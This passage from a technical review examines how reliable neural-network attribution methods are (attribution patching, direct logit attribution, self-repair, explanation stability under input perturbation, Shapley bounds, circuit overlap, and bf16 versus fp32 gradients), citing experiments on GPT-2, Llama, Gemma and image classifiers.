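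Cancellation also wasn't the main reason for misses among attention components. A head divides its attention among positions with a softmax, a function that turns scores into weights that add up to 1. If there are two positions and their scores differ by 8, the higher-scoring one has a weight of 0.9997, and the slope of the softmax there is almost zero. Lowering that position's score by 10 cuts its weight to 0.12, but a straight-line estimate predicts a drop of only 0.003. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after. On the Barcelona prompt, this fix removed more of the misses than GradDrop did. They call attribution patching with both corrections AtP\*.

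They also offer a check that works whatever the cause of a miss. It patches random subsets of components and, for each component, compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the effect of any component outside the top of the ranking. The check assumes that the effects of components are roughly additive, which several of the experiments below give reason to doubt.

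### Effects that change sign between prompts

Researchers usually want to know what a component does across many prompts, which creates another opportunity for cancellation. A head that raises the right answer by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 2 on another has an average effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio:

1 − |Σ I| / Σ |I|

The sums run over prompt pairs. The ratio equals 1 − 1/κ, where κ is the cancellation factor, so a ratio of 0.9 corresponds to a factor of 10. They found frequent cancellation on a standard test called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Jessica".

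For this reason, they average the absolute values of the estimates, deliberately overstating some components. The head in the example scores 2, although the size of its average effect, which is what they want to estimate, is 0. They accept this because patching will expose a false alarm. They did not measure how many misses taking absolute values prevents.

Using many prompts also makes GradDrop less useful. Whether a component's direct and indirect effects cancel depends heavily on the prompt, so a component that is hidden on one prompt pair tends to show up on others. Someone explaining a single output has no other prompts to average over. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop only for single prompt pairs. For larger sets, they recommend the attention fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

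### Heads that erase earlier heads

Direct logit attribution has the opposite weakness. It scores only a component's direct effect, so it can greatly overstate the component's total effect. Suppose an early head adds 5 to a word's logit, and later heads respond to its output by adding −4.5. The scores are 5 and −4.5, which correctly sum to 0.5. But removing the early head would also remove the later heads' response, so it would lower the logit by only 0.5.

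Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of this in GELU-4L, a model with four layers. Its running vector has only 512 dimensions, far fewer than the components that write to it. Researchers had suggested that some components might free up space by erasing what earlier ones wrote. To look for erasure, Janiak and colleagues measured how much of a component's output b remains in the running vector a:

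PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²

For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the first two layers, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of L0H2's output. They were responding to L0H2, because the ratio stayed at 0.91 when Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that determines what those heads write.

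They then compared contributions to the logit gap between the model's top two predictions on 30 samples of training text. L0H2's contribution had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the erasing heads' contribution that depended on L0H2. On average, the erasing heads cancelled 61% of L0H2's contribution.

The adversarial examples are four prompts on which L0H2 seems to matter. After a phrase about something being in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution gives L0H2 a high score for favouring "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, its score barely changed, while the same replacement changed other high-scoring heads' scores much more. They conclude that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. That may go slightly too far, since a constant contribution can still affect the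 output, and on average 39% of this one remains after the six erasing heads. But the score clearly isn't evidence that the head computed the object's location.

Janiak and colleagues want to avoid giving false credit, so they advise averaging scores over prompts with different right answers, which makes spurious scores cancel. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values to prevent this cancellation, because they want to avoid missing important parts of the model.

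### Does removal cost what the scores predict?

If a component's direct contribution to the output measured its importance, removing a set of components would lower the output by the sum of their contributions. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tested this on a model with GPT-2 Small's design, which has 46,080 components, each a neuron or one channel of an attention head. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest direct contributions to the logit of the predicted word lowered that logit by only 42%, 50% or 47% of the sum of their contributions.

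Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, in which the remaining components change what they compute and make up for part of the loss. Some of the shortfall may have a simpler cause: removing components shrinks the running vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and inflates every logit. In the original GPT-2, this effect is strong enough to make the ratio of the actual to the predicted drop in the logit negative. Oskin therefore recommends measuring the difference between the predicted word's logit and that of its closest competitor, which a uniform shift can't change. The figures of 42 to 50% are for the raw logit, although in that model the two measures usually gave the same direction of effect.

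Cancellation among the direct scores was severe too. The contributions against the predicted word were typically 20 times as large as the net total, which implies a cancellation factor of 41. Over 18 models, the median was 7 times the net total, for a factor of 15. So the number of components that "carry" a prediction depends on which total one divides by. In Oskin's model, the top 53 components add up to 90% of the net total, but 23,971 are needed to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values.

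Oskin prefers the smaller count, and removal tests give it some support. Removing the 13 highest-scoring components typically changed the prediction, while removing 13 at random changed it at most 5% of the time. But the 53 components leave out positive contributions worth about 20 times the net, on the grounds that negative ones offset them. High scores were also a poor guide to which components are enough to produce a prediction. With everything else at that position set to zero, the eight highest-scoring components reproduced the predicted word only 7% of the time. A search that added the components supplying their inputs, then discarded unnecessary ones, found sets that did reproduce it, with a median size of eight. Some important components seem to have low direct scores because they supply inputs to others.

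A small total can magnify such discrepancies. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) changed the counts of two symbols in a prompt and measured the resulting change Δ in a model's preference between two answers. They prove that if the effect of removing some heads differs from the sum of their direct scores by at most ε, the predicted share of Δ that depends on those heads is off by at most ε/|Δ|. With ε = 0.1, this bound is 3% for the largest effect in their main experiment (3.18) and 42% for the smallest (0.24).

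This is a worst case, and it didn't occur here. A small total allows a bad explanation but doesn't make one likely. Removing one head eliminated 91% of the smallest effect, whereas removing twelve eliminated only 66% of an effect eight times as large. Li and colleagues chose the heads by testing them together, so this isn't a direct test of the bound.

### Components that stand in for each other

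Even exact patching can hide a component. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched every head of GPT-2 Small in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the test with Michael and Jessica. Each corrupted prompt had three different names. One head, L9H9, copies the right name to the output. Inserting its clean activation into a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, but inserting its corrupted activation into a clean run lowered it by only 0.294. The head ranks first among all heads in one direction and twelfth in the other.

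The gap between these two effects is the interaction:

effect of removing = effect of restoring + interaction

For L9H9, that is 0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281. The cancellation factor is 16.5, but that doesn't make 0.294 inaccurate, because patching measures it directly instead of subtracting one estimate from another. The interaction reflects curvature, so it is zero if the output responds linearly to the changes in the component and in everything that bypasses it, and it tends to be small if the two prompts are similar. When the corrupted prompts only swapped the names, the two rankings of heads correlated at 0.92, compared with 0.51 for the prompts with three names.

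Either ranking can miss important heads when used alone. Ranking by removal lowered four backup heads, which behave like L9H9, from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th. Ranking by restoration dropped eight of nine heads that detect or keep track of the repeated name out of the top 26, because restoring one of them has no effect unless the others also work.

Groups of heads interact as well. Removing the 26 heads that researchers had identified as the circuit for this task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is removed, a reversal that no list of scores for single heads could have predicted.

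Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, try to recover the hidden heads by preventing compensation. When they patch a set of heads, they hold some later components at their original values, and they average over many such choices. The heads that normally copy the name scored 0.14 when patched as a group in the usual way, and their backups scored 0.74. With the later components held fixed, the scores were 1.16 and 0.60. The usual scores measure what the model would lose without a group, while the new ones reflect more of what the group does when the model is working normally. Both can be correct, so a component with a low usual score may still be important.

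### When the opposition is part of the computation

As in the model of the mouse retina, opposing contributions can be a regular part of how a language model works. McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses whatever word the model is currently predicting, and Rushing and Nanda found late neurons that oppose an earlier head and whose opposition weakens when that head is removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such opposition explains self-repair in general. On this view, a component that was already pushing against the signal pushes less when a removal weakens the signal, and nothing new switches on.

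A simple example gives numbers much like Oskin's. If a head adds 4 to a logit and a later component subtracts half of whatever the head adds, the total is 2. Removing the head then lowers the logit by 2, which is 50% of the head's direct score, even though no repair has taken place.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting them, they varied the strength λ of the signal, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. If opposition is permanent, a later component's contribution should follow a straight line:

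E(λ) = own + γλ

For example, if own = 0.5 and γ = −2, the component contributes −1.5 normally and 0.5 when the signal is removed. A researcher who looked only at those two values would think a backup had switched on, but a real switch would keep the contribution constant until the signal fell below some level.

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. The rescaling that complicates Oskin's results explained at most 4.5% of the change in the cases they checked.

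The same framework explains why the amount of self-repair depends on how a component is removed. If a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for the matching false one, setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −5 for the true statement, which is far beyond a reversal, and to λ = 5 for the false one, which strengthens the signal.

Counterweights probably don't explain everything. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their outputs were related to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. Other smooth curves might also fit as well as a line. In a model with only linear responses, removing a head and restoring it would have the same effect, but for L9H9 the two effects were 0.294 and 2.575. Still, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the same name task followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

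When one part of a model really does oppose another, a large cancellation factor describes the model correctly, and an explanation that hid the opposing terms would be worse. The factor is also a poor measure of how much the opposition matters. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions without using the obvious word. Among prompts where the word was very likely without the instruction, its probability fell from 0.93 to 0.22 when the model complied, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 when it failed. In the last layer, the neurons added 9.7 to the forbidden word's logit and the attention heads subtracted 1.2 when the model complied. When it failed, the neurons added 12.4 and the attention heads subtracted 0.8.

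Those averages give cancellation factors of only 1.3 and 1.1, though separate scores for each neuron and head could give much higher ones. Patching confirmed that the late layers matter. Replacing their activations with ones from a run without the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 in the successful cases, while doing the same in early layers had no effect.

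## How far do attributions move when the input changes slightly?

A gradient gives a model's slope at a single point. If the slope changes quickly, two nearly identical inputs can get very different explanations, even when the model gives both the same answer. A condition number can measure this sensitivity too, but for changes in the input's features rather than in the terms of a sum.

### The condition number of a gradient

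*Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023) applies condition numbers to whole neural networks. An explanation is a function of the input as well, so it has a condition number too. Take the simplest explanation, the gradient ∇f(x). If the input moves by a small δ, the gradient moves by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≈ ‖Hδ‖ ≤ ‖H‖ · ‖δ‖

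Here ‖H‖ is the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector. Dividing by ‖∇f(x)‖ gives the relative change in the gradient. Dividing again by ‖δ‖/‖x‖, the relative change in the input, gives the condition number:

κ = ‖H‖ · ‖x‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖

For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 50(x₂ − 1)² has gradient (1, 100(x₂ − 1)), which is (1, 0) at the point (1, 1). The Hessian's only non-zero entry is 100, so κ = 100 × √2 / 1, or about 141. Raising x₂ to 1.01 changes the input by only 0.7%, but the gradient becomes (1, 1), a change of 100%. Both features now seem to matter equally, whereas only x₁ seemed to matter before.

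The output rises only from 1 to 1.005, and its condition number, ‖∇f‖ · ‖x‖ / |f|, is just 1.4. Lowering x₁ by 0.005 at the same time would return the output to exactly 1 and leave the new gradient at (1, 1), so someone who checks only the prediction would see no change.

Gradient times input also has a condition number of 141, and its scores go from (1, 0) to (1, 1.01). Integrated gradients is much steadier here because it averages the slope over the whole path. From a baseline of (0, 1), its score for x₂ rises only from 0 to 0.005.

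One factor in κ, the size of the input ‖x‖, is partly an artefact because it depends on where the scale has its zero. If we measured both features from 0.9, the same point would be (0.1, 0.1) and κ would drop to 14, although the model and its gradient wouldn't change. Many image pipelines subtract an average from every pixel, so condition numbers from two pipelines aren't comparable unless both measure ‖x‖ from the same zero.

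### Why ReLU networks need separate care

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each piece the gradient is constant and the Hessian is zero, so the formula gives κ = 0, which would mean perfect stability. At the border between two pieces, where a neuron switches on or off, the gradient jumps and the Hessian doesn't exist. The scores for the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂) jumped when x₂ went from −1.01 to −0.99, but κ = 0 on both sides of the jump.

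This problem also applies to probabilities. A softmax at the end of the network adds some curvature, but that curvature doesn't indicate whether kinks are nearby.

One way out is to use a step of fixed size: choose a relative size ε, and look for the largest relative change in the explanation over all perturbations of that size. The answer then depends on ε, because a larger step can cross more kinks. Another way is to replace each ReLU with a smooth function called softplus:

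softplus(z) = log(1 + e^(βz)) / β

Softplus has a slope that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and a second derivative that peaks at β/4. With β = 1 the peak is 0.25. With β = 100 it is 25, but the bend is only a hundredth as wide, so the slope still changes by 1 in total. The condition number of the smoothed network therefore depends heavily on β, which the analyst chooses and which is not a property of the original network.

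Language models often use smooth activation functions such as GELU, so the formula applies to them directly. But large weights into a neuron can make the bend so tight that a small step crosses it, and then the second derivative at the starting point gives a poor estimate of how far the attribution moves.

### The first attacks on explanations

Researchers first noticed the problem in image classifiers. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, had classified correctly, and tried to change each explanation without changing the label. No pixel value could move by more than a set limit, at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Their program took 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the difference between the old explanation and the new one. (In a ReLU network that direction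 is undefined because the second derivatives are zero, so they computed it with softplus and then tested the result on the original network.)

They tried attacks with three goals: lowering the scores of the 1,000 most important pixels, shifting the centre of mass of the scores across the image, and moving the scores to a chosen region. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the third attack moved the focus of the explanation to a cloud above the truck. It worked for gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. Integrated gradients was generally the hardest of the three methods to attack, as the two-variable example would suggest.

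Ghorbani and colleagues explain that the gradient correctly describes the network's slope at both the original and the altered image, and that the two slopes differ. Of the four sources of change, this one is a real change in the model's computation, and more precise arithmetic would reproduce it exactly.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned the idea into a measurement. For an input x with explanation φ(x), they searched nearby inputs x′ for the largest value of

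L̂(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

They tested seven methods, including LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many random changes to an input, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses the model's coefficients as scores. SHAP is a family of programs that estimate Shapley values. They computed L̂ for 100 test images of handwritten digits, and every method's scores changed substantially under small perturbations, with LIME's changing the most. They also tried a larger network on a photograph of a bull mastiff. The search found an almost indistinguishable photograph that the network gave the same label with nearly the same probability (0.7307 instead of 0.7308), but the gradient map looked very different.

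Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that methods like LIME and SHAP, which only query the model, are less stable than gradient methods. I expect this ranking to depend on two features of the design. First, their stability measure, L̂, is an absolute condition number, so multiplying all of a method's scores by ten multiplies its L̂ by ten, and different methods' scores come in different units. Later "relative stability" metrics divide by the size of the explanation. Second, LIME and SHAP use random draws, so they can give two explanations of the same input. If rerunning LIME moves the scores by 0.01, then comparing two inputs 0.001 apart gives a ratio of about 10 even if the model's output doesn't change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't report how much the scores moved on an unchanged input, so their results for these two methods combine sampling noise with real sensitivity to the input.

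Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new explanation. Starting from a photograph x and a target explanation hᵗ, they looked for an altered photograph x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation, g the network's output, and γ a weight. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target and the second holds the output still. They could give a photograph of a dog the explanation of a cat, or make the scores spell out a sentence saying that someone had manipulated the explanation. On the VGG-16 network, they ran the attack on 100 images for each of six methods, including integrated gradients and a version of LRP. Every image kept its label, and the vector of class probabilities typically moved by about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

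Their theory connects the attack to κ. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, so the gradient can turn quickly only where the surface bends sharply. They prove that between two inputs a distance D apart along this surface, the gradient's direction changes by at most |λ|D, where λ is the largest curvature in the region. The curvatures come from the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, so multiplying by ‖x‖ gives a condition number like κ, restricted to input changes that keep the output the same. In the two-variable example, λ is 100 at (1, 1) because the curved direction happens to lie along the surface.

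The bound on λ is proportional to β for a softplus network and infinite for a ReLU network, which is why Dombrowski and colleagues recommend computing explanations with a small β. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input also limits how fast the explanation can change. Both remedies change what the explanation measures.

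### Worst cases and ordinary noise

An attack finds the most damaging direction, but noise from a camera or a compressed file has no reason to point that way. In a model with d inputs, a random perturbation δ changes the gradient by a typical relative amount of

(‖H‖_F / √d) · ‖δ‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖

where ‖H‖_F is the square root of the sum of the Hessian's squared entries. Suppose the model curves in only one direction. Then ‖H‖_F equals ‖H‖, and random noise does √d times less damage than an attack of the same size. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the factor is about 390.

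Ghorbani and colleagues reach a similar result for a network with a single neuron, whose output depends only on w · x. When the input changes by δ, the relative change in the gradient is proportional to w · δ. An attacker can give every entry of δ the same sign as the matching weight, so the small contributions add up, whereas with random signs most of them cancel. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest this is why they found low-resolution images harder to attack than larger ones.

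When Ghorbani and colleagues moved every pixel up or down by 8 at random, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. Such noise would be almost harmless if trained networks curved in only one direction, so the networks must be sensitive in many directions. But the measure exaggerates the visible change, because two neighbouring pixels with similar scores can easily swap places in the ranking. The random changes moved local patches of the maps but left their overall shape much the same, while the attacks moved the centre of mass.

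Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to an image of a digit. The predicted probability barely changed, but several explanations did. The explanations from LIME and from occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in output, changed dramatically. The test used one digit and three noisy copies, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

A condition number bounds how far a small attack on the input can move an attribution, and it tends to greatly overestimate the effect of noise. It may be more useful for ranking inputs by sensitivity. *Adversarial Ink* (2023) argues that, for attacks on predictions, a condition number is mainly useful for finding which images are more sensitive than others, since some small attack exists for nearly every image.

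An adversary who controls the model has even more freedom. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that the adversary can retrain a model to give almost any gradient explanation without changing its outputs on realistic data, because those outputs don't determine the model's slopes in directions that lead away from the data. A test that perturbs only the input may miss this manipulation, since it changes the model and leaves the input fixed.

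### Bounds for methods that remove features

Shapley values and related methods compare outputs with and without a feature and don't use the gradient. In the two-variable example, with (0, 1) as the baseline, raising x₂ from 1 to 1.01 moves the Shapley values only from (1, 0) to (1, 0.005), while the gradient moved from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, turn this advantage into a guarantee. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. For Shapley values, with baseline values or random values from the data in place of missing features, they prove that

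‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

Moving the input by a distance r changes v(S), the output when only the features in S are present, by at most Lr. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most 2Lr. The vector of all d Shapley values therefore moves by a Euclidean distance of at most 2√d Lr. The same bound holds for attributions computed by leaving out one feature at a time.

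The bound doesn't depend on curvature, so kinks in the function don't affect it. A gradient explanation is stable only if the slope changes slowly, which is a much stronger requirement than a limit on the slope itself.

However, some programs fill in missing features with values that are plausible given the remaining features, and then L becomes L + 2BM. B limits the size of the output and is 1 for a probability. M limits how fast the plausible values change as the known features change. For two normally distributed features with unit variance, the formula from Lin and colleagues gives M ≈ 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9, 5 at 0.99, and infinity at 1. The bound is therefore weakest when the features largely duplicate each other.

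To test the theorem, Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on four artificial features, then perturbed 50 inputs in 50 random directions at each of 50 distances. The Shapley values always moved less than the bound allowed. They moved more when the researchers filled in missing features from the remaining ones, and the difference grew with the correlation between two of the features. Stronger weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) made Shapley values steadier in neural networks trained on wine-quality data and handwritten digits. This fits the theory, since smaller weights mean a smaller L.

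Lin and colleagues rightly call their bounds conservative. L must cover the steepest slope anywhere, even far from any real input, and the factor 2√d is 56 for a digit image with 784 pixels. The test used random perturbations, so some of the gap between theory and experiment may exist because nobody searched for the worst direction.

The guarantee also concerns absolute changes. By completeness, the length of the vector of scores is at least |f(x) − f(b)|/√d, where b is the baseline. Combining this with the theorem gives a bound on the relative condition number:

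κ ≤ 2d · L · ‖x‖ / |f(x) − f(b)|

If the output is close to its value at the baseline, the total attribution is small, so this bound is very large and the relative sensitivity can be large too.

A second theorem covers changes to the model. If the outputs of two models differ by at most η on every input, their Shapley values differ by at most 2√d · η. For the digits, if the outputs differ by up to 0.001, the bound allows the vector of scores to move by up to 0.056. "Every input" includes the odd images that result from replacing some pixels with baseline values, so agreement on ordinary test images isn't enough. Replacing them with plausible values instead avoids this problem, because the models then need to agree only on realistic inputs.

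Both theorems are about exact Shapley values. In practice programs sample, and sampling noise doesn't shrink as two inputs get closer together.

### SHAP and LIME with rounded ages

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured both that noise and the effect of changing the input. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel trained it once on exact ages, then sorted ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins and gave the unchanged forest the midpoint of each person's bin. The bins either had equal widths or held roughly equal numbers of people. Each time, he explained the predictions for the same 120 people using LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a random selection of feature subsets.

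As a control, Patel reran each method on the exact ages with new random draws. These reruns typically moved age's score by 0.0003 for KernelSHAP and 0.0022 for LIME. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that rounding the ages moved the score more than rerunning the method did. A "large" change is one above the 95th percentile of the changes from rerunning KernelSHAP.

| Bins | KernelSHAP change ÷ rerun noise | LIME change ÷ rerun noise | People whose predicted class changed | Large KernelSHAP change, same class |
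|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% | 45% |

Without the control, LIME would have seemed to respond to the rounding in all six cases, but in four of them the change was no larger than a user would get by running LIME twice. This doesn't show that LIME ignores the rounding, because Patel used the same random draws before and after rounding, so even a very small effect would show up.

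The last two columns show changes in predictions separately from changes in attributions. Most people kept their predicted class, but many of them got a measurably different score for age. For KernelSHAP, the size of the change in age's score had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.76 with the size of the change in probability, compared with about 0.10 for LIME. Patel suggests that completeness may explain part of this difference. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the output and its average, so any change in the output must change their sum, whereas LIME can account for a general shift by changing the constant term of its linear model.

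Even a very small change can count as "large" here, because KernelSHAP has so little noise. With ten bins, age's typical score moved by about 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point of probability, which hardly anyone would care about. With three bins of equal width, it moved by 0.0215, about four times the typical change in the probability itself. But using three bins is not a slight change in the input, since it made everyone under 41 29.2 years old and moved people's ages up or down by an average of 6.4 years.

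Rounding barely changed the ranking of features. The typical rank correlation was at least 0.979 in every case, and the top three features typically stayed the same. A reader could therefore ignore the rounding when identifying the most important features, but not when judging how much age mattered, at least with three bins.

Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, putting the rounding step in front of the model is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model on rounded data. The attribution movement that remains after allowing for sampling therefore reflects a real change in what the model computes. The ratios come from one feature, one dataset and one forest, so they probably won't carry over to other settings.

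### Circuits that change with the prompts

For internal components, a small change in the input usually means another prompt of the same kind, such as one with different names. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced how scores vary between such prompts and how this affects the circuits researchers build from the scores. A circuit is a small set of connections that supposedly carries out a task.

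They began with exact activation patching in GPT-2 Small, on two tasks: naming the right person, as in the example with Michael and Jessica, and completing a year with a later one. They patched each connection between components separately on each prompt. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's score was typically about half the mean. These scores involve no approximation and no random sampling within a prompt, so nearly all of the variation must come from real differences in how much a connection matters on each prompt.

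After Méloux and colleagues replaced exact patching with attribution patching, the straight-line estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They call the increase approximation noise, though the estimate is always the same for a given pair of prompts. Its error varies from prompt to prompt because the curvature does. The estimates were also smaller on average than the exact scores, and a smaller mean raises the ratio of standard deviation to mean even if the spread stays the same.

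Averaging over many prompts reduces the error from this variation. With 100 prompts, the relative error of the mean is a tenth of the single-prompt ratio of standard deviation to mean, so it is about 5% for exact patching and 10% when the standard deviation equals the mean. But even a small error can change which connections a program selects for a circuit, because it can swap a connection just above the cutoff with one just below it.

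Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 14, the overlap is 14/26, or 0.54. The team tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model with about a billion parameters, and added a third task in which the verb has to agree with its subject.

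| What changed | Result | Source of change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with exact patching | Standard deviation about half the mean | Real change |
| Exact patching replaced by attribution patching | Standard deviation often above the mean | Approximation, on top of real change |
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset, with repeats | Average overlap 0.561 | Sampling |
| New datasets from the same generator | Average overlap 0.790 | Sampling |
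| Prompts paraphrased | Average overlap 0.799 | Real change |
| Method of estimation and other settings | Overlap as low as 0.071 | Approximation, mixed with changes in what the score means |

None of these experiments isolates rounding.

The averages combine very different results. With redrawn prompts, the overlap on the name task was 0.67 for GPT-2 Small but only 0.39 and 0.34 for the two Llama models. On the verb task, GPT-2 Small had an overlap of 1.00, but only because its circuit had a single connection. Excluding that case would lower the average from 0.561 to about 0.50.

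Redrawing the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones, which is also odd, because for datasets of equal size both procedures should give averages that vary about equally. Méloux and colleagues take the result as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts. But the circuits also differed in quality. On the name task, circuits from redrawn prompts disagreed with the full Llama model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The two experiments probably differed in some other way too, such as the size of the datasets, so the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 may be weak evidence about the effect of sampling.

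Changing the settings produced the lowest overlaps. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of estimation method, type of replacement activation and way of combining scores, and compared each circuit with the most central one. On the name task, circuits of nine and six connections shared only one, an overlap of 0.071. On the year task, circuits of 10 and 28 connections shared three. With circuits this small, a few borderline connections can change the overlap a lot.

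Both circuits for the name task disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, and both circuits for the year task disagreed with it on about 20%. The two year-task circuits are quite different but seem to be about equally good explanations. Neither name-task circuit reproduces the model's behaviour well enough for the difference between them to mean much.

Another experiment corrupted prompts by adding random noise of varying strength to the word vectors. The circuits changed with the strength, and their overlap was most erratic at about 0.2. This doesn't fit any of the four sources, because increasing the strength changes what is being measured, from which connections matter for a small disturbance to which matter for a large one.

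Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for GPT-2 Small on the year task and got 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend redrawing the prompts at least 100 times and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. Listing how often each connection appears would be more informative, since it would separate the seven from the hundreds that appear less often.

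## What do lower precision and larger models do to attributions?

Isolating the effect of rounding requires keeping the input and weights fixed and changing only the arithmetic, which none of the experiments with altered inputs does. In 2026, several researchers ran this test on language models. When they switched from fp32 to bf16, some gradients barely changed, while others pointed in an unrelated direction.

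### Gradients that change direction in bf16

In *More Bits Won't Fix It*, Lee (2026) trained Gemma-4, a family of open models from Google, to locate liver lesions in CT images using LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Lee computed the gradient of the loss with respect to these matrices in bf16 and in fp32, from identical weights, and measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

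In the 12-billion-parameter model, the gradients agreed in the upper half of the layers, with cosines of at least 0.98 on prompts with CT images. They were unrelated in the lowest third of the layers, with median cosines of 0.02 and 0.01 in the two halves of that third. The table shows the agreement in the lowest layers for several models and kinds of prompt. A token is a word piece or an image patch.

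| Model | Layers | Prompt | Cosine between bf16 and fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 48 | CT images, 2,400 to 3,600 tokens | median 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 48 | Text, 200 to 350 tokens | median about 0.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 48 | Text, about 730 tokens | median 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 48 | Text, about 2,260 tokens | median −0.13 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60 | CT images | −0.41 to 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60 | Ordinary photographs | −0.04 to 0.15 |
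| Gemma-4-31B | 60 | Text, about 210 tokens | 0.19 to 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60 | Text, 2,170 tokens | −0.41 to 0.40 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42 | CT images | 0.08 to 0.96 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 | CT images | 0.67 to 0.93 |

To test whether the fp32 gradient was reliable, Lee added artificial rounding errors to the fp32 run by multiplying every number in every layer's output except the last by 1 + σε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. On five image prompts, all 25 runs with σ = 10⁻⁶ or less kept a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original gradient. Since fp32's rounding errors are around 10⁻⁷, the fp32 gradient is a sound reference. The cosine fell below 0.9 in two of ten runs at σ = 10⁻⁵, seven of ten at 10⁻⁴, and nine of ten at 10⁻³, where half of the cosines were negative.

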